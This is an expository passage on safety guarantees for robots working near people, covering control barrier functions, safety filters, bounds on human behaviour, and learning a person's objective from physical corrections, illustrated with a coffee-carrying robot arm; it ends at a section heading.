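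$$\dot{h}(x, u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

Here $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The general definition allows other increasing functions of $h$ on the right. The inequality lets the robot approach the boundary, but more and more slowly, because the limit on how fast $h$ can fall tightens as $h$ shrinks. When $h$ reaches zero, it cannot fall any further, so a robot that always obeys the inequality never leaves the set.

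The robot's usual controller, which knows nothing about the inequality, proposes an action $u^{\text{task}}$. A small optimisation then finds the closest action that obeys it:

$$u = \arg\min_{u'} \|u' - u^{\text{task}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(x, u') \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

If the proposed action already obeys the inequality, the result is that same action. For many robots the inequality is linear in the action, and a computer can solve the problem many times a second.

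For the arm that must not spill, a suitable barrier function is $h = d - v^2$, the distance to the laptop minus the distance the arm needs for a gentle stop. If $b$ is the braking, $h$ changes at the rate $-v + 2vb$, and the inequality becomes

$$b \ge 0.5\left(1 - \frac{\alpha h}{v}\right)$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 per second and the usual controller would continue at 1 m/s without braking. The optimisation changes nothing when the cup is two metres from the laptop. If the cup is still moving at 1 m/s, the optimisation requires braking of 0.25 m/s² at 1.5 metres, 0.4 at 1.2 metres, and the full 0.5 at one metre. The arm therefore starts to slow down earlier but more gently. A larger $\alpha$ delays the intervention, which starts only 1.2 metres away when $\alpha = 5$.

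The choice of $h$ matters more than the choice of $\alpha$. The distance $d$ alone does not work as a barrier function because the arm cannot stop instantly. When the cup is one centimetre from the laptop, $d$ is positive at any speed, but at 1 m/s no permitted braking satisfies the inequality. Wang and colleagues note that there is no universal method for finding a valid function, and that different valid functions describe different safe sets, often smaller than the largest one. The safety value function gives the largest set but is harder to compute.

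Real controllers also act at intervals, and a condition that holds at one instant might fail before the next. At 1 m/s, the cup moves one centimetre in a hundredth of a second. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) use the corresponding rule for separate time steps, which requires $h$ to keep at least a fixed fraction of its value from one step to the next. They prove that, for a simple model in which the robot commands velocities directly, the error from applying the continuous rule in steps vanishes as the steps get shorter.

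Yang and colleagues used barrier functions to train a humanoid robot in simulation. An optimisation corrected the robot's unsafe actions, and the reward favoured actions that needed no correction. The real robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without correction. Running without correction saves computing power on the robot, but leaves nothing to stop a bad command that the training did not prevent. The trials are evidence that the robot learned to respect the constraints, but they don't guarantee that it always will.

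### The three parts of a safety filter

A robot with a safety guarantee keeps checking its actions while it works. Bajcsy and Fisac define a safety filter as having three parts: a fallback policy, a monitor, and an intervention rule. The fallback policy is designed only to avoid failure, regardless of the task. The monitor checks whether the fallback policy could still keep the robot safe after a proposed action. The intervention rule allows the action if it passes this check and replaces it otherwise.

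For the coffee arm, the fallback policy can be to brake at 0.5 m/s² and then hold still. Suppose the arm receives a new command every tenth of a second, and its task controller always proposes to continue at 1 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 1 metre. When the cup is 1.2 metres from the laptop, the monitor calculates that it will be 1.1 metres away when the next command is due. That leaves enough room for a gentle stop, so the filter allows the command. At 1.05 metres, the same command would leave only 0.95 metres, so the filter rejects it, and the arm brakes immediately and stops five centimetres from the laptop.

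The monitor can look up a precomputed safety value or simulate the fallback policy each time. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares the states in which three filters that rely on a fallback policy stay inactive. A filter can intervene by switching, as in this example, which gives the fallback policy full control at the last moment. It can also optimise, making the smallest change to the task controller's command that passes the monitor's check, as a barrier function does. Wang and colleagues warn that switching can make a robot jerk back and forth if its task controller keeps driving it towards the boundary.

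Filters also let designers separate safety from performance. Hsu and colleagues describe a perfect filter, which overrides an action only if it could take the robot out of the largest safe set at the next step. A designer can then look for the task policy that performs best with the filter in place, without adding a safety constraint to the task, and the result is as good as solving the whole constrained problem. The policy and the filter can also treat uncertainty differently. For example, a robot arm could choose its path by averaging over what the owner might prefer, while its filter guards against the worst case.

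### A guarantee for any task policy

Most safety filters work on physical quantities such as positions and speeds. Bajcsy and Fisac extend the idea to any AI system that interacts with people, by applying the filter to the system's internal state $z^R$. Their theorem has two premises. The monitor must accept the fallback policy's action in the starting state, and the person must always act within the predictive action bound. If both hold, then with any task policy at all, the filtered system satisfies

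$$z^R_t \notin \mathcal{F}^R \quad \text{for all } t \ge 0$$

where $\mathcal{F}^R$ is the inferred failure set.

The theorem is useful in practice because it holds for any task policy. The guarantee is the same even if the policy is a large neural network that nobody understands, or one designed to spill the coffee.

The proof is a short induction. A state is fallback-safe if following the fallback policy from there on would keep the system out of $\mathcal{F}^R$ forever, whatever the person did within the bound. A fallback-safe state cannot be a failure, so it is enough to show that the system visits only fallback-safe states.

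The starting state is fallback-safe, because the monitor accepted the fallback policy's action there and the monitor is accurate. Suppose the state at time $t$ is fallback-safe. If the monitor accepts the proposed action, the fallback policy can still keep the system safe from the next state, so that state is fallback-safe. If the monitor rejects the proposed action, the system takes the fallback action. Since the fallback policy could keep the system safe from time $t$ on, it can continue to do so from the next state. The state at time $t+1$ is therefore fallback-safe in both cases, and by induction so is every later state. An intervention rule that substitutes a different action must choose one that the monitor accepts, so the reasoning for accepted actions covers it too.

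The proof does not require a good fallback policy. A coffee arm that could brake only at 0.1 m/s² would need five metres to stop from 1 m/s, but its filter would still prevent every failure in the inferred set by making the arm move very slowly across the table. Bajcsy and Fisac note that weak fallback policies generally force the filter to intervene often and keep the system within a smaller safe set.

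### What the guarantee depends on

The theorem relies on an accurate monitor. If the monitor rejects a safe action, the arm brakes unnecessarily and delivers the coffee late, but if it accepts an unsafe action, the induction fails at that step and the theorem guarantees nothing after that.

Learned monitors make both kinds of error. Oh and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate safety values for a simulated racing car, then let their filter pick the closest acceptable action from the whole range of steering, throttle and brake commands. This was not safe enough, so they had to restrict the choice to blends of the driver's command and the fallback policy's command, which the network's errors affected less. Bajcsy and Fisac accept that systems with learned components will probably have only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, and that these do not rule out rare but disastrous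 failures.

The filter also assumes limits on what people do, which it cannot enforce. If the monitor allows for a push of 0.5 m/s² and somebody stumbles into the arm much harder, the cup may end up in a state from which no braking can protect the laptop. The guarantee also covers only the inferred failure set, so the arm can satisfy the theorem and still serve milk to an allergic guest.

A robot can also go from safe to unsafe because of something it learns. Suppose the arm treats the cup as empty and carries it at 1 m/s, half a metre from the laptop. With an empty cup the arm can stop in time, so the value is 0.25. Then the camera gets a view into the cup and shows that it is full. The arm can now brake at only 0.5 m/s² without a spill, and by the same distance measure its value is $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$. To prevent this, the monitor has to allow, before the arm picks up speed, for what the camera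 might later show.

### Averages and worst cases

Bajcsy and Fisac's own recursion does not fully deal with this case. They write the safety value of an internal state $z$ as

$$V(z) = \max_{u^R}\; \min_{u^H}\; \min\left\{\ell(z),\; \mathbb{E}_{o}\big[V(f(z, u^R, u^H, o))\big]\right\}$$

where $o$ is what the robot observes next. The recursion takes the worst case over the person's actions, but it takes an average, $\mathbb{E}_o$, over the observations. If the observation is uncertain, an average cannot support a guarantee for every outcome.

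Suppose the arm assigns a 90 per cent probability to the cup being empty and will find out at the next step. The expected value is $0.9 \times 0.25 + 0.1 \times (-0.5) = 0.175$, which is positive, so a monitor built on the recursion lets the arm continue at full speed. But one time in ten the cup turns out to be full, and the arm can no longer avoid both the laptop and a spill.

The average does not limit the probability of failure either. A 10 per cent chance of a value of 10 outweighs a 90 per cent chance of a value of $-1$, so a monitor could approve an action that leads to failure nine times out of ten. The result also depends on the units of the margin. If the designer measured the margin for full cups on a scale ten times larger, the value for a full cup would be $-5$ and the average would be $-0.275$. The monitor would then reject the same action, although the failure set had not changed.

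The theorem still holds, because it applies to any monitor that accurately predicts whether the fallback policy will succeed. The problem is with what Bajcsy and Fisac call the perfect filter, which uses the value from this recursion as its monitor. In general, that monitor is accurate in the sense the theorem needs only if the robot can predict its next observation, or if every possible observation leads to a value of the same sign. Replacing the average with a minimum over all possible observations would fix the monitor. The arm would then treat the cup as full until it had looked, and the units of the margin would no longer affect the decision.

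A worst-case rule has a price. The coffee arm would only have to slow down, but a robot that prepared for every conceivable observation might never move. Designers who find this too cautious can ask for a probabilistic guarantee, which Hsu and colleagues write as

$$P(x_t \notin \mathcal{F} \text{ for all } t) \ge 1 - \delta$$

for a small probability of failure $\delta$. They consider this suitable for a robot vacuum cleaner, whose occasional failures people may tolerate if they are rare enough. In high-stakes settings such as driving, they warn that statistical assessments can miss rare events that matter a great deal. With any $\delta$ above zero, the robot may fail even when all its assumptions are true. An average margin gives neither this guarantee nor the worst-case one.

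### A driver's sense of control

Even a filter that works perfectly takes decisions away from somebody. In the theorem, the person's actions are disturbances that the robot must withstand, but in shared control the filter checks and alters those actions. Someone guiding the coffee arm by hand would feel the filter resist them or take over.

Oh and colleagues studied this with 83 volunteers in a realistic racing simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Leaving the track or touching the other car counted as a failure. One group of 29 drove with a conventional switching filter, which did nothing until the car reached the edge of the estimated safe set and then took over completely. Another group of 29 had what the researchers call a human-centred filter, which looked for the smallest change to the driver's command that satisfied

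$$Q(x, u) \ge \gamma\, V(x)$$

Here $Q(x,u)$ is the safety value if the car takes action $u$ now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The constant $\gamma$ was 0.7, so no single action could reduce the value by more than 30 per cent. A solution always exists when the car is inside the safe set, because the fallback action gives $Q = V$, which is at least $0.7V$. The remaining 25 volunteers had no filter. Both filters used the same learned safety values, so they differed only in how they intervened.

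Everyone drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes under their group's condition, and another five minutes without help. Before the middle session, the researchers told all three groups only that they might get help from an AI, so differences between the groups were less likely to come from expecting help. The groups also started with similar driving experience.

Drivers with the human-centred filter had almost no failures, significantly fewer than drivers with no filter, but the difference between the two filters was not significant. Most of the improvement came from keeping cars on the track. Collisions also fell, but the drop was not statistically significant. The researchers had deliberately not trained the filter against a worst-case opponent, because such a car could always swerve into the driver, and guarding against this would make overtaking impossible.

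The human-centred filter was active for 30.3 per cent of the driving time, compared with 19.7 per cent for the switching filter, but it changed the driver's command less on average (0.184 against 0.305 on the study's scale). The car's movements were also less jerky with the human-centred filter. In questionnaires, drivers with this filter reported a significantly stronger sense of control than those with the switching filter, and they were more satisfied than either of the other groups. Drivers with the switching filter felt less in control, on average, in the second session than in the first.

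The filter that intervened more often left people feeling more in control. Control engineers often call a switching filter "least restrictive" because it leaves the operator alone for as long as possible. That description is mathematically correct, but it did not match what the drivers felt. The human-centred filter intervened earlier and more gently, and it also took account of what the driver was trying to do. Any of these differences could have produced the effect, and the study cannot separate them.

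Oh and colleagues also conclude that their filter does not reduce people's sense of control compared with having no filter, but the evidence for this is weaker. Drivers without a filter gave the highest average ratings for control. Although the difference was not statistically significant, groups of 25 and 29 people could easily be too small to detect a modest loss. The questions about control were reasonably consistent with each other (reliability score 0.72). Those about predictability scored only 0.18, so the finding that drivers considered the switching filter less predictable than no filter deserves little weight.

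People may also have come to rely on the filters. In the last session, without help, both groups that had used a filter drove slower laps than they had with it, while the drivers who had never had one kept improving. These differences were not significant either, and the sessions were short. A household robot would work beside the same people for years, so they would have much more time to get out of the habit of watching what it does.

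## Assumptions about how people will behave

A safety guarantee covers only the human actions that its designer allowed for, a set called the predictive action bound. Suppose the coffee arm is moving towards a person at 1 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² in an emergency, even if that spills the coffee. It needs half a second and 25 centimetres to stop. A person who walks towards it at 2 m/s covers a metre in that time, so the arm must start braking when they are still 1.25 metres away. If the designer assumes that people approach at no more than 0.5 m/s, 50 centimetres is enough. The two distances differ only because the predictive action bound changed, since the arm, its brakes and the failure set are the same.

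The lower bound lets the arm work much closer to people, but is dangerous if wrong. If the person lunges at 2 m/s from half a metre away, they reach the arm after 0.18 seconds, while it is still moving at about 0.65 m/s.

Neither distance accounts for what happens after the arm stops. Someone who keeps walking will bump into the stationary arm, and the coffee may scald them. If that counted as a failure, no starting distance would be large enough for a person who can move faster than the arm can retreat, and the safe set would be empty. The designer can avoid this by counting contact as a failure only while the arm is moving. That choice makes the person responsible for not walking into a stationary arm, which seems fair for an adult who can see it but less so for a toddler.

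### Comparing safety concepts

Self-driving cars raise the same questions, and companies and researchers have proposed several competing answers. To compare them, *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) defines a safety concept as a pair of functions of the state of the world. One returns a number that measures how safe the state is, and the other returns the set of actions allowed to each agent. The paper does not try to establish which concept is best.

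Reachability analysis can supply both functions. The safety value $V$ measures safety, and the allowed actions are those that keep $V$ from falling. In discrete time, the general calculation is

$$V(x) = \operatorname*{opt}_{u^R \in \mathcal{U}^R}\; \operatorname*{opt}_{u^H \in \mathcal{U}^H}\; \min\{\ell(x),\; V(f(x, u^R, u^H))\}$$

where each "opt" can be a maximum or a minimum. A designer can adjust three parts of it:

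- **The agents' reactions.** An agent that maximises $V$ helps to avoid a collision, while one that minimises $V$ helps to cause it. In the max-min game behind the safety filter, the robot maximises and the person minimises. The person also chooses second, with knowledge of the robot's action, which makes the game more pessimistic.
- **The allowed actions.** The sets $\mathcal{U}^R$ and $\mathcal{U}^H$ can contain everything that is physically possible or only what the designer considers reasonable.
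- **The scoring of danger.** The margin $\ell$ is often a distance, but it can also reflect severity. Leung and colleagues suggest scoring head-on collisions as more dangerous than others.

They show that several existing concepts fit this scheme, including two rules for self-driving cars, Safety Force Field and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The table compares four concepts, all with distance as the margin. The last column applies each concept to the arm and a person approaching each other at their top speeds of 1 m/s and 2 m/s, with a look-ahead of half a second. In this example, the arm can stop only by braking at 2 m/s². The person can stop at any rate from 2 to 4 m/s² under Safety Force Field, but always stops at 4 m/s² under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

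| Safety concept | Agents' reactions | Allowed actions | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward reachable sets | Both act to cause a collision | Everything physically possible | 1.5 m |
| Worst-case game | The robot avoids a collision and the person causes one | Everything physically possible | 1.25 m |
| Safety Force Field | Both choose the most dangerous allowed action | Only manoeuvres that end in a stop | 1.0 m |
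| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | Neither has a choice | One fixed rate of braking each | 0.75 m |

A forward reachable set contains every state that an agent could reach by a given time, and the safety check tests whether the two agents' sets overlap. This check is always at least as cautious as the worst-case game with the same actions, because it leaves out the robot's ability to brake in response to the person. Where the other two concepts rank in caution depends on the braking rates. For cars, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety also checks motion along the road and across it separately, and treats a state as unsafe only if both checks fail.

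### Action limits and responsibility

A limit on what someone may do is partly a prediction and partly a claim about what they ought to do. Leung and colleagues use limits to represent responsibility in an example where one car merges into a lane with a fast-moving car already in it. They reduce the steering and acceleration limits of the car already in the lane because they hold that it should be less responsible for avoiding a collision. They cap the merging car's speed but leave it full control of its steering and acceleration. The unsafe set then reflects the merging car's duty to leave enough space when it cuts in.

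The effect of a limit depends on whether the calculation treats an agent as helpful or hostile. If the agent is helpful, a tighter limit means others can expect less help from it and have to do more themselves. If it is hostile, a tighter limit leaves others fewer dangerous moves to guard against, and the agent becomes responsible for not making the moves the limit excludes. The merging example uses the max-min game, which treats the car in the lane as hostile. Tightening that car's limits therefore makes the merging car's task easier, which fits poorly with the aim of giving the merging car more responsibility.

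Assuming that people near the coffee arm move no faster than 0.5 m/s makes them responsible for not lunging. A designer might accept this for trained factory staff but not for a home with small children, even if children lunge only rarely.

Limits can also vary with the situation. In another example, a car keeps only a fifth of its steering range at top speed and only a fifth of its acceleration range at its lowest speed. Leung and colleagues set these limits by hand but propose learning them from data. They argue that traffic recordings may not be enough. Recordings do not show whether people found a manoeuvre acceptable or what they would have preferred instead, so researchers would have to ask them.

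### Inferring confidence from motion

In control engineering, a system's operational design domain is the set of conditions and behaviour under which it should operate safely. In aircraft collision avoidance, for example, the domain includes limits on each aircraft's thrust and angle of attack. Bajcsy and Fisac note that, without good models of people, the safest choice has traditionally been a rigidly pessimistic domain, which often makes robots too cautious even in ordinary interactions. Researchers have therefore tried to derive tighter bounds from models of human behaviour, but these models are sometimes wrong.

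Bajcsy's dissertation addresses this by having the robot estimate how well its model fits the person in front of it. In her main example, a small quadcopter flies through a room where a pedestrian is walking. It predicts the pedestrian's path with the noisily rational model, assuming that they want to reach a known goal by the shortest route. Instead of fixing $\beta$, which sets how closely people follow that objective, the quadcopter keeps a probability $b(\beta)$ for each of five values and updates it after every observed movement:

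$$b_{\text{new}}(\beta) \propto P(u^H \mid x;\, \beta)\; b(\beta)$$

A pedestrian might leave the predicted path to avoid a spill that the quadcopter cannot detect. This is sensible, but it looks irrational under the robot's model. Bajcsy therefore interprets $\beta$ as the robot's confidence in its model rather than as a measure of the person's rationality.

The same update works for a hand near the coffee arm. Suppose the model gives moving away from the arm 2 more units of reward than moving closer, and the arm starts with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 2$ equally likely. After three movements away, the probability of $\beta = 2$ is 85 per cent, and the arm predicts only an 8 per cent chance that the next movement will be towards it. If the hand then moves towards it, the probability of $\beta = 2$ falls to 19 per cent, and the predicted chance of another such movement rises to 37 per cent.

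A person's behaviour may also become easier or harder to predict over time. The quadcopter's estimate allows for this by including a small chance, at each step, that $\beta$ has been redrawn from the initial distribution. Old observations gradually lose their influence, so the robot does not stay cautious for ever after one unexpected action.

*Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025) uses a related idea for people who may not be paying attention to danger. Its robot predicts a mixture of deliberate actions, which follow the person's goal and concern for safety, and random actions, which ignore both. The robot also updates its estimate of whether the person is concerned about danger. The random part gives every action in the model a minimum probability. For example, if the random part has a weight of 10 per cent and there are ten possible actions,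 each has a probability of at least 1 per cent.

### How far the predictions widen

When $\beta$ falls, the predicted probability spreads over more positions, and the quadcopter's planner has to avoid more of the room. The planner rejects any point on a path where the probability of a collision exceeds a threshold, such as 1 per cent. With a threshold of zero, it would avoid every position the pedestrian could physically reach (the forward reachable set).

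With any higher threshold, the predictions only approach that set. The predictions can also become so spread out that the planner stops reacting to them. If the pedestrian is equally likely to be in any of 200 places and the quadcopter would hit them in only one, the probability of a collision is 0.5 per cent, and the planner accepts the point. The problem gets worse for predictions further into the future, because the pedestrian could be in more places.

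The planner also evaluates a path only by its most dangerous moment. A path with ten moments of 0.9 per cent risk each would pass, although its total risk would be 8.6 per cent if the risks were independent. Bajcsy argues that assuming independence would be far too pessimistic, because someone who is out of the way at one moment is probably still out of the way a fraction of a second later. The robot can also replan as it moves. But she accepts that the method does not provide a strong safety certificate.

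To test inferred confidence, Bajcsy and her co-workers recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings, then replayed them around a simulated quadcopter. They compared inferring the confidence value, $\beta$, with fixing it at 0.05 or 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, inferring $\beta$ did not make the quadcopter less safe or less efficient. When people had to avoid a coffee spill missing from the robot's model, the quadcopter that inferred $\beta$ almost always kept a safe distance and reached its goal faster than with either fixed value, both of which brought it closer to the person. In the third setting, people walked to two known goals and then to an unknown one. All three versions kept similar distances, but the one that inferred $\beta$ was several seconds faster.

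These results suggest that a robot can be cautious without taking longer if it is cautious only when its model fits badly. But the walks were recordings, so nobody could react to the quadcopter. Bajcsy also did not model how people respond to robots, and relied on the robot's falling confidence in its model to compensate.

### From probabilities to bounds

A prediction can be wrong about exact probabilities and still be right about which human actions are very unlikely. Another chapter of the dissertation uses this to turn predictions into bounds. The robot discards human actions whose probability density falls below a threshold and treats the remaining ones as equally possible. It then computes every position the person could reach with those actions.

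The robot has to repeat this at each step, because an action that is unlikely now may become likely later. If a person might be heading for either of two doors, a step towards the left door makes further steps to the left more likely. If the robot kept its initial belief throughout, it would be assuming that the person chooses a door again at every step. The robot therefore calculates how each possible movement would change its belief as well as the person's position.

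In simulations, the restricted sets were about 45 per cent as large as the full forward reachable sets. They were about twice as large as the sets from an ordinary probabilistic predictor, but they contained the person's true positions more reliably when the person headed for an unknown goal or avoided an unknown obstacle.

Bajcsy and her co-workers also demonstrated the difference with a wheeled robot and a real pedestrian. The robot's model contained two goals, but the pedestrian walked to a third, midway between them. The ordinary predictor forecast that the pedestrian would go to one side or the other, and the robot collided with the pedestrian. With the full reachable set, the robot had to leave the test area to keep clear of the pedestrian. With the restricted set, it changed course early and reached its goal without a collision. This was only a demonstration, but it shows that a robot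 can fail through too much caution as well as too little.

### Returning to the worst case

The max-min game can also use restricted action sets, so that the robot guards against a hostile person who can take only plausible actions. Bajcsy and her co-workers did this for a car merging into traffic. They model the other driver using a game in which one driver leads and the other responds, each with their own objective. The robot infers both $\beta$ and whether the human is leading or following.

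The robot lists possible trajectories for the human's car and discards those with a probability below 0.001. It takes the most extreme acceleration and turning rate among the rest as the new action bounds, then looks up an unsafe set it has already computed for similar bounds. The unsafe set shrinks when the model fits well, because few trajectories remain. If the model fits badly, the probabilities become nearly equal, so the robot discards none of the trajectories and goes back to assuming the worst case.

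This works only if the threshold is low enough. If 500 trajectories are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.002, and the robot keeps them all. If 2,000 are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.0005, and the robot would discard them all even though it should guard against every one.

The researchers simulated 20 interactions for each of three types of driver in two settings, a roundabout and a highway lane change. The table gives the override rate, which is how often the safety controller took over from the robot's planner.

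| Simulated driver | Roundabout: worst-case bounds | Roundabout: adaptive bounds | Highway: worst-case bounds | Highway: adaptive bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the game model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Follows it imperfectly | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Does not follow it | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

No collisions occurred under either kind of bound. When drivers followed the model, the robot's reward, a measure of how well it met its own objective, was about 28 per cent higher with adaptive bounds at the roundabout and 24 per cent higher on the highway. When drivers did not follow the model, the advantage almost disappeared, as expected if the robot goes back to assuming the worst case.

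The confidence estimate and the game both mattered. Without the confidence estimate, the robot collided in 25 per cent of roundabout interactions with drivers who did not follow the model. Without the game, it had no collisions, but its override rate with cooperative drivers was 24.7, no better than with worst-case bounds. A model that ignores the robot's influence cannot account for another driver making room for it, so the confidence estimate stays low.

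The absence of collisions is weaker evidence than it looks, because even if the true collision rate were 13 per cent, there would be about a 6 per cent chance of seeing none in 20 interactions. The drivers who did not follow the model held their controls constant, as a distracted driver might, so the test shows that the robot can detect a driver who ignores it, but not that it can respond in time to one who suddenly swerves.

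In another test, which replayed 200 recorded interactions from real traffic, the adaptive unsafe sets were smaller than the worst-case ones. Drivers entered the adaptive sets less often, but they still entered them. Even bounds based on what each driver actually did next were more cautious than real driving.

### Rare behaviour

The main objection to learned bounds is that the most dangerous human behaviour is often rare, so a model may give it almost no probability. Lowering confidence in the model helps only after the robot has seen something unexpected, and by then it may already be too close. In the opening example, an arm that trusts the 0.5 m/s bound can be half a metre from the person when the lunge begins. If it then returns to the worst-case assumption, it is already inside the 1.25 metres that assumption requires. Bajcsy acknowledges more generally that even a guarantee for one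 planned path would not ensure that the robot could find a safe path when it next plans.

Researchers have recently tried to give learned bounds a known error rate, often using conformal prediction, which sets a bound from past errors without assuming a particular probability distribution. A designer might record the top speeds of 99 people approaching the arm and use the 95th lowest as the bound. If the next person comes from the same population, they have at least a 95 per cent chance of staying within it.

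The guarantee has two limits. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) describes it as marginal, meaning it holds on average, and as dependent on exchangeability, meaning the order of past and new cases must carry no information. If 5 per cent of visitors are running toddlers, a 95 per cent bound could hold for every adult and fail for every toddler. If people behave differently when the arm starts working closer to them, the old recordings no longer represent the new situation.

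*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) relaxes the second requirement, but its limit on the average error is looser. It applies this limit to predictions of a control barrier function's value and derives a margin that keeps the robot safe with high probability. Markov's inequality illustrates how a limit on the average error can lead to such a margin. If the average error is at most 2 centimetres, the probability of an error of 20 centimetres or more is at most 10 per cent. A higher probability of safety requires a wider margin, which again makes the robot more cautious.

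Some of that caution may be unnecessary. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) argues that standard conformal methods can fail to separate rare errors in inferring what a person is doing from errors in the safety filter. In a simulated encounter between a vehicle and a pedestrian, separating the two made it possible to certify a substantially less restrictive filter. The rare inference errors still matter, because a filter that works perfectly for a cooperative pedestrian may not protect one whose behavior the robot has misread.

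Defenders of learned bounds can reply that worst-case bounds also have drawbacks. Bajcsy's *Safety & Uncertainty in Human-Robot Interaction* shows a robot car that abandons a merge and swerves around another driver even though that driver is yielding. A robot that brings someone insulin can fail by waiting. Bajcsy and Fisac ask for safety under "any conceivable human behavior", but they also want the pessimism to be appropriate, and they describe how to achieve this in data-driven models as an open problem.

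Planning for the worst case restricts a robot more when it has to move fast. At speed $v$, the coffee arm needs $v/2$ seconds to stop, so it must keep a distance of $v + v^2/4$ from a person who may approach at 2 m/s. It can therefore move at 0.45 m/s from half a metre away and at about 0.1 m/s from ten centimetres, which is slow but fast enough to hand someone a cup. A car merging onto a highway cannot slow down that much without creating a new danger, so a learned bound would help it more, but an error in that bound would also do more harm.

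## Learning a person's objective from physical corrections

A person who sees the coffee arm heading for the laptop can push it aside. Robot arms built to work near people usually respond safely to a push, but then continue as before. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes three common responses. The arm can resist the push as if it were an error. It can go slack and let the person guide it. Most often it uses impedance control, which makes it behave as though springs held it to its planned path, so it yields when pushed and returns when released.

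None of these responses changes the robot's objective, so its plan stays the same. Losey and colleagues, whose work is the basis for a chapter of Bajcsy's dissertation, assume instead that people often push a robot on purpose because it is doing the task wrongly. The push is then evidence that both the path and the weights that produced it are wrong.

### A hidden objective

In the model, the person has a cost in mind that the robot cannot observe. For a trajectory $\xi$, it is

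$$C_w(\xi) = w \cdot \Phi(\xi) = \sum_i w_i\, \Phi_i(\xi)$$

where $\Phi_i(\xi)$ is the total of feature $i$ along the trajectory, such as the seconds that the cup spends above the laptop. Pushing also costs the person effort, so they would rather the robot got the task right without help. The weights $w$ are a hidden part of the state, and each push is an observation about them. Problems of this kind, in which an agent must act without seeing the whole state, are called partially observable Markov decision processes.

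To learn from a push, the robot needs a model of how probable that push would be under each possible set of weights. Losey and colleagues use the noisily rational model, in which people mostly choose pushes that lead to a low cost. A robot that treats pushes as random disturbances in effect assumes that each push is equally probable under every set of weights, so no push can change its estimate of the weights.

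An exact solution would choose the robot's best action by considering every objective the person might have and every push they might still make. Computing this is far too slow for a moving arm. Losey and colleagues note that the solvers of the time could not exactly solve even a toy problem with four state variables within a second. A real arm has many more, even before adding the unknown weights.

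### From a push to a corrected path

Losey and colleagues therefore separate learning from planning. The robot updates its estimate of the weights whenever someone pushes it, and plans as if it will know the true weights from the next moment on. It sensibly never relies on the person to steer it. But it also has no reason to act just to learn more, so an arm that is unsure about the laptop will not slow down to give its owner time to object.

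They also replace the probabilities for all possible weights with a single best estimate, $\hat{w}$. This saves a great deal of computation, but the robot no longer has a measure of how certain the estimate is.

The last simplification is to compare whole paths instead of single actions. The robot converts the push into the path that the person presumably wanted:

$$\xi^H = \xi^R + \mu A^{-1} U^H$$

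Here $\xi^R$ is the robot's planned path, $U^H$ contains the force of the push at the current time and zeros at all other times, and $\mu$ sets how far a given force bends the path. The matrix $A^{-1}$ spreads the push over neighbouring points, so the path bends smoothly while its ends stay in place. For a path of five evenly spaced points, a push that moves the middle point by 10 centimetres moves each of its neighbours by 5 centimetres.

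After updating the weights, the robot plans a new path and follows it with impedance control. It replans from the original starting point, even if the person is holding the arm somewhere else. If it replanned from the arm's current position, the person would feel no resistance and could not tell whether the robot had learned the correction or needed another push.

### Deriving the update

The robot assumes that the corrected path has a low cost for the person and stays fairly close to the original one, because large changes take more effort:

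$$P(\xi^H \mid \xi^R; w) = \frac{e^{-w \cdot \Phi(\xi^H) - \lambda \|\xi^H - \xi^R\|^2}}{\int e^{-w \cdot \Phi(\xi) - \lambda \|\xi - \xi^R\|^2}\, d\xi}$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly effort counts. The integral in the denominator runs over every possible path, so the robot cannot compute it directly. Bajcsy uses Laplace's method, which replaces the exponent with a quadratic curve around the robot's own path. If that path is at the peak of the curve, the integral is approximately $e^{-w \cdot \Phi(\xi^R)}$ times a factor that depends on the curvature. Bajcsy drops this factor on the assumption that it matters little. Taking logarithms then gives

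$$\ln P(\xi^H \mid \xi^R; w) \approx w \cdot \big(\Phi(\xi^R) - \Phi(\xi^H)\big) + \text{terms without } w$$

This is a rough approximation. The robot's path is the best under its current estimate, but the calculation treats it as the best under every set of weights the robot considers, including those that would make the push worthwhile.

The expression is also linear in $w$, so on its own it would favour infinitely large weights. The robot's prior belief prevents this. Bajcsy models it as a bell curve around the starting estimate $\hat{w}$, with variance $\alpha$, so the robot looks for the weights that maximise

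$$w \cdot \big(\Phi(\xi^R) - \Phi(\xi^H)\big) - \frac{1}{2\alpha}\|w - \hat{w}\|^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the update rule:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{new}} = \hat{w} - \alpha\big(\Phi(\xi^H) - \Phi(\xi^R)\big)$$

If the push reduces a feature, the weight on that feature goes up, because the person has shown they want less of it. The rule has a minus sign because the weights define a cost, whereas Bajcsy writes it for a reward, with a plus sign. The variance $\alpha$ is the learning rate, so a robot that is less sure of its starting weights changes them more after each push.

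In the earlier example, the arm chooses between a direct path of 0.8 metres, with one second above the laptop, and a detour of 1.3 metres. It starts with a weight of zero on time above the laptop. A person's push bends the direct path so that the cup would spend only 0.4 seconds there. With $\alpha = 1$, the weight rises to 0.6 and the cost of the direct path rises to 1.4, so the arm takes the detour. The detour avoids the laptop completely, whereas the bent path would still have passed over a corner of it.

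When a person pushes the robot several times, the rule treats each push as independent evidence and adds up the changes. This can mislead the robot if someone first moves the arm aside to get a better grip and then lowers it. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) relaxes the independence assumption by learning from connected corrections together.

### When the hand slips

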